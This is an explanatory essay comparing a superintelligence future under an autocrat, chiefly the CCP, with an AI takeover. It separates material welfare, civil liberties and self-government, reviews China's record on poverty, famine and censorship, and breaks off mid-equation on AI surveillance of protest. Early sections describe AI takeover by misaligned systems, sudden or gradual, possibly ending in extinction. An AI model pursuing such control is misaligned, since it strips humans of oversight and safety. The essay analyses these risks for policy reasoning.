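# Material welfare and political freedom in judging an AI future controlled by an autocrat

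## The two futures compared, and what counts as welfare and as freedom

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect someone to build it often worry about two outcomes. In one, the AI works as intended, but an autocrat whom nobody elected controls it. In the other, no human controls it, because it has goals that nobody meant to give it and people cannot take control back. Much of the debate about the autocrat concerns China, where the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has governed since 1949 without competitive national elections and where several leading AI developers work.

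Aligned AI here means AI that reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not the controller is good. Some writers reserve the term for AI that is good for humanity. In an autocrat-controlled future, an unelected ruler or ruling party holds decisive power through aligned AI. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals nobody intended take lasting control from humans, whether or not humans survive.

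Suppose the autocrat's AI cures most diseases and makes everyone comfortable, and nobody ever votes again. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively predicts something like this, with fairly high average welfare in a society still "meaningfully unfree". Taking the ruler's values as given, how good or bad would this future be for ordinary people, and how would it compare with a takeover?

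### Life under an autocrat with aligned AI

*Alignment to Evil*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an authoritarian who understood what a superintelligence project was about to produce would try to take control of the project, and would have the army and police to do so. He would then make his own empowerment the AI's goal. The post argues that a developer could do little about this, and gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that would lose any major disagreement with the Chinese government.

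The AI would then do work that autocrats have always needed people to do. It could run the farms and factories, design drugs, audit officials, read everyone's messages and fly the police drones. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and workers sometimes strike, but an AI that reliably does what the ruler intends would do neither.

An ordinary day under the autocrat could still be pleasant. A woman of eighty might wake up in good health because an AI system found her cancer early and designed a treatment. She would have a comfortable flat and no need to work. She could garden, argue with her sister about a film and book a trip to the coast. But no newspaper would investigate the ruler. If the city decided to clear her street, an AI official would answer her complaint politely and within seconds, but if the answer was no, she could not vote anyone out. If she organised her neighbours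 to protest, her phone might stop opening the gates at the railway station. Officials in the Chinese province of Henan did something similar in 2022, when they turned the Covid-19 health codes of angry bank depositors red to keep them from gathering.

She might not mind most of this most of the time. Mohammed Mupenda, a journalist who began his career reporting on politics and human rights in East Africa, told The Common Reader, in *Firsthand*, that life without fair elections is relaxing, since citizens are less concerned with public affairs and "you're not responsible for what happens to your country". He was being wry, and he preferred not to say which country he comes from.

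She lives under a fairly mild autocracy, but a future controlled by an autocrat could be anything from that to a permanent police state. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, treats autocracy as any government in which power is highly concentrated, and totalitarianism as the form of autocracy in which the state forces the whole population into complete subservience. Totalitarianism usually involves mass violence, intrusive policing and an official ideology. Most totalitarian regimes so far have lasted only a few decades. One that lasted for centuries or millennia would count as stable totalitarianism, and the fear is that a ruler with superintelligence could achieve this.

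### Life after an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, no human holds decisive power, not even a former autocrat. The takeover could be sudden, with AI systems seizing weapons, infrastructure or governments, or it could happen without any single moment of defeat. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as it replaces human labour and thought, one improvement at a time. They expect controls such as voting and consumer choice to erode.

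Daily life would depend on what the AI systems want, which nobody knows. If they want the planet for something else and give humans no weight, everyone may die. The more comfortable outcome assumes that keeping humans well would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, if the AIs care even slightly about human welfare, that might be enough for people to survive with a high quality of life, but permanently without control over the future.

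To the woman, that version could be hard to tell apart from her day under the autocrat. In both, she has her health, her flat and her garden, and she cannot remove whoever or whatever decides about her street. The two futures differ in the goals of the ruler. A human ruler has recognisably human motives, which may include affection for his people and a desire for revenge. A misaligned AI's possible goals range more widely, and some would lead to human extinction. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking the human case is worse, with many reservations.

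### Four things to keep apart

Material welfare means living standards, health and length of life. People can compare income, disease rates and life expectancy across countries without first agreeing about politics.

Political freedom consists of civil liberties and self-government. Civil liberties protect people's ability to speak, publish, worship, assemble, dissent from the government and get a fair trial. Self-government is a population's power to choose, remove and constrain its rulers.

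Civil liberties and self-government usually occur together, but they don't have to. For most of the twentieth century, the people of Hong Kong had a fairly free press and independent courts but almost no self-government, under a governor whom London appointed. Something like the reverse happened in the United States in 1918, when a federal court sentenced the socialist leader Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for a speech against the First World War. Elections continued, and in 1920 Debs won more than 900,000 votes for president while in prison.

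Personal autonomy, another kind of freedom, means running one's own life by one's own judgement, for example in choosing an occupation, a spouse, a place to live or a religion. People can have a good deal of it without any say in government. *Breaking Down Democracy* (2017), a study by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that today's autocrats mostly do not seek total control over everyday life. Citizens can travel with only occasional interference, and entertainment is varied. Private business can flourish, as can corruption, and civil society can be independent if it does not pursue political change. People who can vote may still lack personal autonomy. Swiss women could vote in federal elections from 1971, but until 1988 a married woman needed her husband's consent to take a job.

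Material welfare is separate from all of these. Qatari citizens have some of the highest incomes in the world and live under an emir they cannot vote out. Malawi is one of the poorest countries, but its voters removed the sitting president in 2020, in the rerun of a flawed election that its courts had annulled. Knowing how long people in a country live, or how much they earn, is not enough to tell whether they govern themselves.

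Ordinary people would have almost no self-government in either future. If the autocrat-controlled future is better or worse for them than a takeover, the difference must come from material welfare, civil liberties that a ruler grants and could withdraw, how much personal autonomy people keep, or the chance that self-government ever returns.

How much each of these matters to a person depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that.

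Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. For a hedonist, freedom improves someone's life only through its effect on how that person feels, now or later.

According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A desire theorist therefore counts losing the right to vote as a harm to anyone who wants that right, even if the loss never makes them unhappy.

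According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or autonomy, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Its defenders disagree about what belongs on the list, and in particular about whether a share in self-government does.

### Two forum comments and what they assume

Two short comments from internet forums show the problems with confusing these measures with each other. The comments aren't scholarship, but they express a common view bluntly enough to make its assumptions visible.

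On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called diodio_yang asked whether others feared what totalitarian governments would do with advanced AI. One commenter was not very worried, reasoning that most of the harms of totalitarian rule come down to a lower quality of life. On this view, suppressing dissent is bad because dissent can lead to reform, which can improve people's lives. The commenter argued that even a totalitarian government presumably prefers its people to live well, other things being equal, so a powerful AI aligned with that government's aims would probably raise the average person's quality of life until the suppression stopped mattering.

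The commenter's argument assumes that political freedom is valuable only as a means to a better quality of life. That may be right, but it depends on what "quality of life" means. If it means material welfare, the commenter has left out, without argument, everything else that might be good for a person. If it means wellbeing in the full sense, an objective-list theorist who puts autonomy on the list will answer that a lack of freedom makes a life worse in that respect, even if its medical care is excellent.

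In reply, diodio_yang instead said that the argument works only if the leaders' interests match the people's, which is likely in the short term but "a big IF in the long run", since old dictators tend to grow more paranoid. This objection is about what rulers will do, so it doesn't settle whether dissent has value in itself or whether the comfortable subject has lost something.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument about repression. It says that Xi Jinping, China's leader, put Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with superintelligence would have no revolt to fear and so no need for camps. If this is right, the ruler would ease repression because nobody could remove him, so people would gain civil liberties and personal autonomy but no more self-government.

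The other comment comes from the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and USG for the United States government. A user called sammyboiz expected the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States would, where the gains might go to billionaires and leave everyone else at best surviving on a basic income. Sammyboiz judged fair distribution to be "at least 100x more important" than the free speech that would be missing under the CCP.

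This assumes that the party would distribute fairly, and would keep doing so when nobody could force it to. sammyboiz admitted knowing little about Xi's administration and assuming that it was less corrupt and cared more about its people. In reply, Jackson Wagner pointed out that Xi has spoken against "welfarism", and that American voters would get several chances to change course while AI transformed their economy. If Wagner is right about the elections, self-government is part of how a population gets a fair distribution, and treating the two as rival goods misdescribes the choice.

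The ratio is not based on any calculation, and it compares less than it seems to. Free speech is one civil liberty among several, so even if the ratio were exactly right, it would not cover the power to remove a government. Fair distribution is also different from material welfare, since equal shares can all be small.

### The decision that depends on the comparison

How the two futures compare affects how much risk of AI takeover is worth accepting to keep an autocracy from leading in AI. That choice currently falls mostly to the United States and its AI companies. Moving faster may keep a democracy ahead, but it may also leave less time to make sure the AI is aligned. A commenter on *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* reported that people who fear a Chinese victory mainly argue that it would make the far future less valuable, not that American control would lower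 the chance of takeover. Their case for racing therefore depends on how bad the autocrat's future would be.

Let L be the value of a future under democratic control, A the value of one controlled by an autocrat, and T the value of an AI takeover, with L the highest. Suppose racing makes the autocrat's future less likely but takeover more likely. Racing is then worth it only if the increase in the probability of takeover, divided by the decrease in the probability of the autocrat's future, is less than (L − A) / (L − T).

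If, for illustration, L is 100 and T is 0, someone who looks mainly at material welfare and expects a generous ruler might put A at 80. The ratio is then 0.2, so cutting the chance of autocracy by ten percentage points justifies at most two extra points of takeover risk. Someone who thinks an unfree life loses most of its worth might put A at 30 and accept up to seven points for the same reduction. The score for takeover matters as much. If A stays at 80 but T is 50, because humans would probably live comfortably under the AI, the acceptable risk rises from two points to four. Anyone who thinks, as Davidson is inclined to, that rule by a human who seized power with AI would be worse than rule by the AI should accept more than one point of takeover risk for each point cut from the chance of such a seizure.

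Real attempts at this calculation include more variables. niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws the uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results, and was surprised to find racing the better option. Others doubt that the trade-off works this way. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is unclear. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) raises the possibility that China's ruling party, being so protective of its own power, might be quicker than Washington to stop an AI that was slipping out of control. If so, holding China back could raise the risk of takeover even if no one cut corners on safety. One commenter there said that, to people who expect AI to be very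 hard to control, racing looks like "competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone".

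## China's record on poverty, health and lifespan

China is the best evidence that people can live well materially under an unelected government. Since the Chinese Communist Party took power in 1949, life expectancy has roughly doubled and almost everyone has escaped extreme poverty. Tens of millions of people also starved to death under the party's rule.

### The figures from 1949 to today

In 1949 China had come through eight years of war with Japan and then a civil war. Only 7 percent of working-age adults had finished primary school, according to *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), a joint report by the World Bank and the Development Research Center, a Chinese government think tank.

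| | About 1949 | 1978 | 2019 | 2024 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 35 to 44 | 66 | 77 | 79 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | up to 200 | 52 | 6.8 | 4 |

The figures in the first column are rough because nobody kept reliable national records of births and deaths. The 1978 and 2019 figures come from the World Bank, and the 2024 figures come from China's National Health Commission. A life expectancy of 79 is about the same as in the United States.

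Income grew slowly at first. According to historical estimates in Martin Ravallion's *Poverty in China since 1950* (2021), GDP per head in 1980 was 2.4 times its 1950 level, growth of about 3 percent a year. From 1978 to 2020 it grew by an average of 8.2 percent a year, multiplying about 27-fold. Zhou and Ouyang (2026), in *High-income status seen around corner*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, report that official national income per head for 2025 exceeded the World Bank's 2024 high-income benchmark of just under $14,000.

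Chinese households receive much less than that, since companies and the government keep a large part of national income. Disposable income averaged about 41,000 yuan, or $5,800, in 2024. In the rural counties that the government used to classify as poor, it was 18,627 yuan in 2025, or about $2,730, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a government website. Official growth rates may also be too high, as they often are in autocracies.

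### How a poverty line works

To count poor people, statisticians ask a sample of households what they earn or consume, and count everyone below the poverty line. To compare countries, they convert local money into international dollars, so that $3 a day means what $3 would buy in the United States.

China's government sets a poverty line only for rural areas. The current line is 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices, or about $2.30 a day. By that standard, 770 million rural people, or 97.5 percent of the rural population, were poor in 1978, and 5.5 million were poor in 2019. The 1978 figure drops to 250 million under the much lower line that officials adopted in the 1980s. In 2021 the government announced that it had eliminated extreme poverty in rural areas.

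China's measured poverty rate also depends on which international line is used. The table gives the share of China's population below several poverty lines that the World Bank has used. The figures for 1981 and 2018 come from the World Bank's joint report, those for 2019 from its *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2023), and the most recent one from its *China* overview page.

| Line per person per day | Year | Share of Chinese people below it |
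|--|--|--|
| $1.90 (2011 prices) | 1981 | 88.1% |
| $1.90 (2011 prices) | 2018 | 0.3% |
| $2.15 (2017 prices) | 2019 | 0.1% |
| $3.65 (2017 prices) | 2019 | 3.0% |
| $6.85 (2017 prices) | 2019 | 24.7% |
| $8.30 (2021 prices) | 2024 | 15.2% |

In 2019, between one in a thousand and one in four Chinese people were poor, depending on the poverty line used. The lowest line reflects what very poor countries consider poverty, and the highest reflects what upper-middle-income countries such as China do. Several experts in Semafor's *Experts call for China to shift poverty metrics* want Beijing to adopt the higher standard. Even that is low by the standards of rich countries. Britain's line is close to $30 a day, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025).

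In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), staff converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars and took the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, which they rounded to $3.00. Our World in Data calculates that inflation alone would have raised the old line only to $2.38. Most of the remaining increase came from poor countries, mainly in West Africa, that raised their own lines after improved household surveys picked up more consumption.

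The change added about 125 million people to the 2022 count of the world's extreme poor. It also made China's progress look larger, because many more Chinese people were below the new line in 1990 than below the old one. CSIS's *World Bank (PovcalNet) Poverty Data*, which the Washington think tank compiled from the older series, reports that 748.5 million people in China left extreme poverty between 1990 and 2018. Our World in Data's *Was the global decline of extreme poverty only due to China?* uses the newer data and puts the number since 1990 at 940 million, with most of the difference due to the new line.

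All these lines are absolute, meaning that what they can buy stays fixed. A strongly relative line, such as half the average income, rises in step with average income. In *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China*, Chen and Ravallion (2020) report that poverty rose by that kind of measure. It rose because incomes became more unequal. China's Gini index, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has it all, climbed from 30 in the mid-1980s to 49.1 in 2008, before falling somewhat.

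The early data are also open to doubt. China has never published some of its national household surveys, and as *Chinese Poverty* (2022) points out, researchers often have to work from averages for groups of households. Some economists object to using dollar poverty lines for a socialist economy, where the state supplied cheap food and housing. They price a basket of basic goods instead, and find that extreme poverty rose in the 1990s when market reforms made these goods more expensive. This objection seriously challenges the figures for the 1980s and 1990s, but it matters much less for comparing 1949 with today, since by any measure people now eat better, live longer and own far more.

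### The famine of 1959 to 1961

Mao Zedong, who led the party until he died in 1976, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. Officials had already merged family farms into collectives, and they now combined the collectives into huge communes where people ate in canteens. They sent millions of farmers to build dams or make steel in backyard furnaces, while crops rotted in the fields. The furnaces often produced only pig iron.

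Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state still relied on inflated reports and took more grain from the countryside than the year before. It exported over four million tonnes that year. A village that had claimed double its real harvest could lose most of its food and sometimes its seed.

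Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that China produced enough food in 1959 to avoid mass starvation, and that death rates were higher in rural areas that grew more grain per person. They argue that the government set each area's grain quota from its past production and could not adjust quickly when the harvest failed, so it took too much from the most productive places.

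In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against "right opportunists", after which officials who reported hunger risked their careers or worse. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people died, the authorities held back some 12,000 letters asking for help, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng's history *Tombstone*. Ambition also made the famine worse. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found that provincial leaders one step short of full membership of the party's Central Committee took more grain from their farmers than full members did.

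The party leadership retreated in 1961. It imported grain, took less from the villages and let families farm small plots again.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Demographers estimate the deaths in those years and subtract the number expected without a famine. Both numbers are uncertain, especially because families often did not register the deaths of babies. Official statistics, uncorrected for missing deaths, imply about 15 million. Ashton and colleagues (1984) estimated 30 million in *Famine in China*, Yang estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter, who worked from party archives, estimated at least 45 million. Ravallion gives a range of 30 to 40 million. A few Chinese writers defend figures below 5 million, but most demographers reject them. If 30 million is right, the famine killed about one Chinese person in 22.

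### Longer lives before the market reforms

Despite the famine, a baby born in China in 1978 could expect to live more than twenty years longer than one born in 1949. *An Exploration of China's Mortality Decline under Mao* (Babiarz, Eggleston and colleagues, 2015) ranks this among the fastest sustained national rises in life expectancy on record.

The government used cheap methods to improve health. It vaccinated people against smallpox, taught midwives to deliver babies hygienically and had villagers clear ditches of the snails that carry schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. From the late 1960s, "barefoot doctors", villagers with a few months of medical training, treated common illnesses. By 1978 primary school enrolment was 96 percent, and infant mortality was less than half the average for countries with similar incomes.

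Babiarz and colleagues compared Chinese provinces between 1950 and 1980 to find out which of these efforts mattered. They used public health archives, provincial yearbooks and a later survey that asked women about the children they had borne. Rising school enrolment and public health campaigns were together associated with 55 to 70 percent of the fall in deaths among infants and young children. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and a province that opened schools may have improved in other ways that the data don't capture. Peace must also have helped, as must new drugs and vaccines, which were cutting death rates in most poor countries at the time.

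India was about as poor as China in the late 1940s and became a democracy, which makes it a useful comparison. Life expectancy rose in both countries, but by the early 1980s it was more than ten years higher in China. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated how many deaths this gap represented. In 1986, India's death rate was about 12 per thousand people and China's was about 7. Across India's population of 781 million, the difference of 5 per thousand comes to 3.9 million deaths a year. At that rate, India lost more people to ordinary poverty and disease every eight years than China had lost in the famine.

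Drèze and Sen weren't recommending one-party rule. Sen has long argued that democracies with a free press don't have major famines, and India has had none since independence. But newspapers that would report a famine paid less attention to the chronic hunger and bad sanitation that killed people every year, and governments could survive elections without fixing them. Autocracy also wasn't the only way to do better. The Indian state of Kerala, whose voters have repeatedly elected communists and voted them out again, reached a life expectancy similar to China's.

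China's health gains slowed after 1978. Life expectancy rose by 11 years over the next 41 years. The communes had paid for health insurance that covered about 90 percent of villages in the late 1970s. After the reformers broke up the communes, coverage fell to about 5 percent of villages by the mid-1980s. Villagers could not vote to restore the insurance, and they mostly paid for their own treatment until the government piloted a new scheme in 2002. Some slowing was likely even without the loss of insurance, because saving babies raises average lifespan more easily than treating cancer in the old.

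### What raised incomes after 1978

Deng Xiaoping, who became China's leader after Mao, began his economic reforms with farming. Under the communes, a family that worked harder had to share the extra grain with everyone else. In 1978 eighteen farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide the commune's land among their households. Deng's government later accepted such arrangements and spread them across the country. Each household now had to deliver a fixed quota to the state and could keep or sell the rest of its harvest. According to one estimate that Ravallion cites, this change accounted for about half of the growth in farm output up to the mid-1980s. The government also paid farmers more for the grain it bought.

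People then left farming. Agriculture employed almost 70 percent of Chinese workers in 1978 and about 18 percent in 2015. Many first found jobs in township and village enterprises, small rural firms that made goods such as bricks and buttons. Later migrants moved to factories in coastal cities and sent money home. They lived there as second-class residents because the household registration system, the hukou, tied schooling and social benefits to a person's place of origin.

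Trade created many of these jobs. The government opened special economic zones on the coast, where foreign companies could invest and produce for export. By 1999 the eastern region's GDP per head was twice that of the rest of the country. The east had a quarter of China's poor in 1995, but contributed 40 percent of the fall in rural poverty over the next seven years.

The World Bank attributes China's fall in poverty mainly to how long its rapid growth lasted. Few countries have ever grown so fast for so many years. China was not unusually good at turning each percentage point of growth into less poverty, and Brazil and Indonesia, among others, did better on one common measure. If incomes had not become more unequal between 1990 and 2010, China's poverty rate would have fallen by another 6 percentage points.

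Many researchers give some of the credit to the way the party promotes officials. Provincial leaders could hope to be promoted if their provinces grew, which gave them a reason to build roads and attract factories. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that faster growth raised their chances of promotion and lowered their risk of losing office. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, studied rank within the party's Central Committee and found no sign that growth was rewarded, though connections to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue all helped. The incentive may have been weaker than the theory suggests, or it may have worked at lower levels of government. It can also do harm, because officials who want promotion will deliver whatever their superiors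 measure, as they did during the famine when they handed over grain that farmers needed to eat.

Most of these causes worked because the state needed something from ordinary people. It needed farmers to grow more grain for the cities, and had learned that it could not command them to do so. The export factories needed tens of millions of workers, and local governments relied partly on taxes from the firms that employed those workers. A ruler whose AI ran the farms and factories would have no such need, so this part of the record is weak evidence about what he would do.

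Public transfers later did more than jobs to help those who were still poor. By 2013 fewer than 10 percent of rural people were poor by the official line, and many of them lived in remote places where they could earn little. The government had abolished its tax on farming in 2006, and it extended basic pensions and health insurance to the countryside. Between 2013 and 2018 public transfers rose from 10 to 20 percent of household income. These payments went largely to people whose labour and taxes were worth little to the state. The health campaigns under Mao are a mixed case, since they kept workers and soldiers fit but also saved babies and old people.

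The payments to the poor show that a one-party state will sometimes look after people it doesn't need economically. But they are a small part of the record, and the government making them had reason to worry about protests and could draw the money from an economy that other people's work had built.

### What China's poverty would have been without Mao's policies

Anyone who measures China's progress from 1978 starts from a low point that the party had helped create. To gauge how low it was, Ravallion estimated how much poverty China would have had in 1980 if it had followed the path of its neighbours South Korea and Taiwan from 1950.

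Ravallion chose them because both were also very poor in 1950, had large rural populations and shared much of China's culture. Both governments intervened heavily in the economy, but they kept family farms, redistributed land to tenants and moved into labour-intensive exports. He argues that China's government could have done the same without giving up political control.

The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that poverty in China would otherwise have fallen by as many percentage points as it did in the comparison countries. In South Korea and Taiwan together, extreme poverty fell 73 points, from 73.3 percent in 1950 to 0.3 percent in 1980. China's rate was 87.5 percent in 1950, so the same drop would have left it at 14.5 percent in 1980. The actual rate in 1980 was 41.6 percent. The difference, 27 points, is about two thirds of the poverty that Deng inherited.

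The 41.6 percent is far below the World Bank's figure of 88.1 percent for 1981 because Ravallion's historical data imply a much lower poverty line, about $0.90 a day at 2011 prices. China had made up the lost ground by 1990 if measured by that line, but not until 2003 if measured by a line of $1.40.

Ravallion tested whether China and its neighbours had already been moving apart before 1950, in which case the gap in 1980 might have nothing to do with Mao. He repeated the calculation for earlier periods going back to 1820 and found an average effect of only 1 point, although single periods ranged from minus 5.7 to plus 8.1 and the oldest data are very thin. He also had to infer household incomes from GDP, which can grow faster than what families have to live on. When he assumed that only three quarters of China's GDP growth reached households, his estimate of actual poverty in 1980 rose to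 51.9 percent and the estimated damage to 37 points. Making the same adjustment for South Korea and Taiwan raised the counterfactual poverty rate only to about 17 percent.

The choice of comparison is harder to defend. South Korea and Taiwan were among the fastest-growing economies in the world, and both received a great deal of American aid. Most poor countries did much worse. In 1984, 86 percent of Indonesians still lived on less than $3 a day, according to Our World in Data's *China reduced extreme poverty fast, but Indonesia hasn’t been far behind*. Mao's economic record would look much less unusual next to Indonesia's. Ravallion's 27 points are best read as the gap between China's results and the best results among similar places.

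### How much credit one-party rule deserves

Ravallion's study compares economic policies rather than political systems. Taiwan was under martial law throughout the period studied, and South Korea had authoritarian governments for most of it. These two cases show that an autocracy can reduce poverty much faster than Mao's did, and that progress can continue after an autocracy ends. Both became democracies from the late 1980s, and both now have longer life expectancies than China and more than twice its average income.

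Other countries have since made similar gains under other kinds of government. Extreme poverty in Indonesia fell to less than 4 percent by 2025, partly under the dictator Suharto and partly under the elected governments that have ruled since 1999. In India it fell from 16.2 percent in 2011–12 to 2.3 percent in 2022–23, by World Bank estimates using the old poverty line. In the world outside China, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2025. Poverty fell faster in China than in most of these places, but much of the progress made there was also made elsewhere.

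The case for giving the party more credit is that it could make plans and carry them out. Deng's government tried reforms in a few places, copied those that worked and kept growth as its main goal for decades. A World Bank report names "effective governance" as one reason for China's success, though its co-authors work for the Chinese government and had reason to welcome that finding. The report also attributes part of China's rise to catching up with its East Asian neighbours, and notes that the country started with advantages such as a healthy, fairly well-educated population and an equal distribution of land.

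The party can take credit for some of those advantages. Its schools and health campaigns left Deng with a workforce that could read and was fit enough for factory jobs, and China did clearly better than India on both counts. Its land reform made rural China more equal, but its activists killed perhaps a million or more landlords and others in the process. Taiwan and South Korea also redistributed land, without killing on anything like that scale.

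China made very fast material progress under one-party rule, but the evidence doesn't show that one-party rule was necessary for it. The gains after 1978 came largely from the party giving up controls it had imposed. One-party rule also made the outcome depend heavily on who was in charge. The government that vaccinated villagers also took their grain in 1959, and no institution in China could remove Mao for it. The market reforms began only after he died.

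## China's record on dissent, minorities and self-government

No institution can remove Xi Jinping either. After Mao, a two-term limit became customary for China's top leaders, but in 2022 Xi took a third five-year term as the party's general secretary. The National People's Congress, whose members the party vets, then voted unanimously to keep him as state president. Citizens directly elect representatives only at the lowest levels, such as village committees, and officials often keep independent candidates off the ballot.

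### Freedom ratings as incomes rose

*Freedom in the World 2026* gives China 9 points out of 100. Freedom House, which publishes the report, scores countries on ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, each worth up to four points. China's score for political rights is minus 2, because it earns one point for safeguards against corruption and loses three because the government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. China gets 11 points out of 60 for civil liberties. Six of those come from four questions about personal autonomy and individual rights, such as whether people can move house, own a business or choose whom to marry.

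V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines the judgements of thousands of experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections and liberal protections, such as courts that can check the government, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*. China has scored about 0.04 in recent years. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts China among 92 autocracies, compared with 87 democracies.

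Both ratings rest on expert judgement, and Freedom House has long relied on US government grants, which gives Chinese officials a reason to dismiss it. But most of the points China misses are for things the party openly rejects, such as competitive national elections, so its low score doesn't depend on subtle judgements.

China's people have so far not gained self-government as the country has grown richer. Its Freedom House score fell from 15 in the 2017 edition to 9 in the 2021 edition and has stayed there, while official GDP per head grew by more than half over the same decade. On V-Dem's index, China has stayed below 0.1 since 1949, through both the famine and the later economic boom.

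It did bring them more personal autonomy, which these ratings capture poorly. In the 1970s the state assigned city people their jobs, and until 2003 couples needed a letter from their employers to marry. Most Chinese people now choose their own work and spouse, and many go abroad on holiday. The government is also loosening the hukou system of household registration, and in 2024 published a plan to abolish it in cities with fewer than three million registered residents.

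### What people can say online

The party owns or licenses the news media, sends editors daily instructions and blocks thousands of foreign websites. Ordinary people still complain about the government online all the time, and the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied which complaints the censors remove.

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) tracked posts from almost 1,400 Chinese social media sites in the first half of 2011. Software downloaded the posts soon after they appeared, before censors could delete them, and checked later which had disappeared. About 13 percent had, mostly within a day. Posts that attacked the party or its leaders were no more likely to disappear than posts that praised them. The censors targeted posts about events that had drawn crowds or might do so, whichever side the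 writer took. They even deleted posts about a run on iodised salt, which shoppers in Zhejiang province wrongly believed would protect them from Japanese radiation.

This method could miss posts that software had blocked before anyone saw them. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts. They randomly varied whether each post was for or against the government and whether it concerned collective action. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be blocked or deleted, while criticising the government made no clear difference.

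Chinese government officials also post on social media while posing as ordinary users. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from a propaganda office in Jiangxi province and estimated that officials across China write about 448 million of these comments a year. Most of the comments praise the country or change the subject, and few argue with critics.

Someone in China in 2011 could write that the mayor was a thief, but could not ask neighbours to meet outside his office. This suited the leadership, which could learn about bad officials from complaints while preventing the people who complained from organising.

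Everyday speech is probably less free than that now. The data for the first two studies are from 2011 to 2013, before most of Xi's crackdown, and Freedom House reports that people have since gone to prison for critical or satirical posts. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) argue that much of the surviving criticism in the original data was about policies on which the government had asked for comments. Studies of deleted posts also miss what people were too afraid to write.

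### Organising and surveillance

The rules are much stricter for groups. Almost everyone who has tried to found an independent party is in prison, under house arrest or in exile. The only legal trade union belongs to the state. Hundreds of thousands of non-governmental organisations are registered, but many are really government bodies, and most provide services such as care for the elderly. Officials have closed nearly all the prominent ones that campaigned to change policy.

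Anyone in China who wants a new phone number must have their face scanned, and many social media platforms require users to prove their real names. In July 2025 the Ministry of Public Security began piloting a single digital identity for use across platforms. The ministry says the system prevents fraud, while rights campaigners fear it will let the police follow a person everywhere online. Police across the country now carry devices, first used in Xinjiang, that copy the contents of a phone.

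Most people can live with all this by staying out of politics. If someone doesn't, the police can hold them in secret for up to six months under "residential surveillance in a designated location". If prosecutors bring a case, the court will almost certainly convict, since Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand. Many prosecutions rest on confessions, some of which police obtain by torture.

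### Whether AI reduces protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

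Police bought more software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Growing cities might simply have had more of both, so the researchers also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but gives the police no other reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

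Finding out whether the systems reduce protest is harder, because police buy them where they expect protest. The researchers asked instead whether weather that usually favours unrest produced less of it where police already had more AI. Leaving out the controls for place and time, their equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

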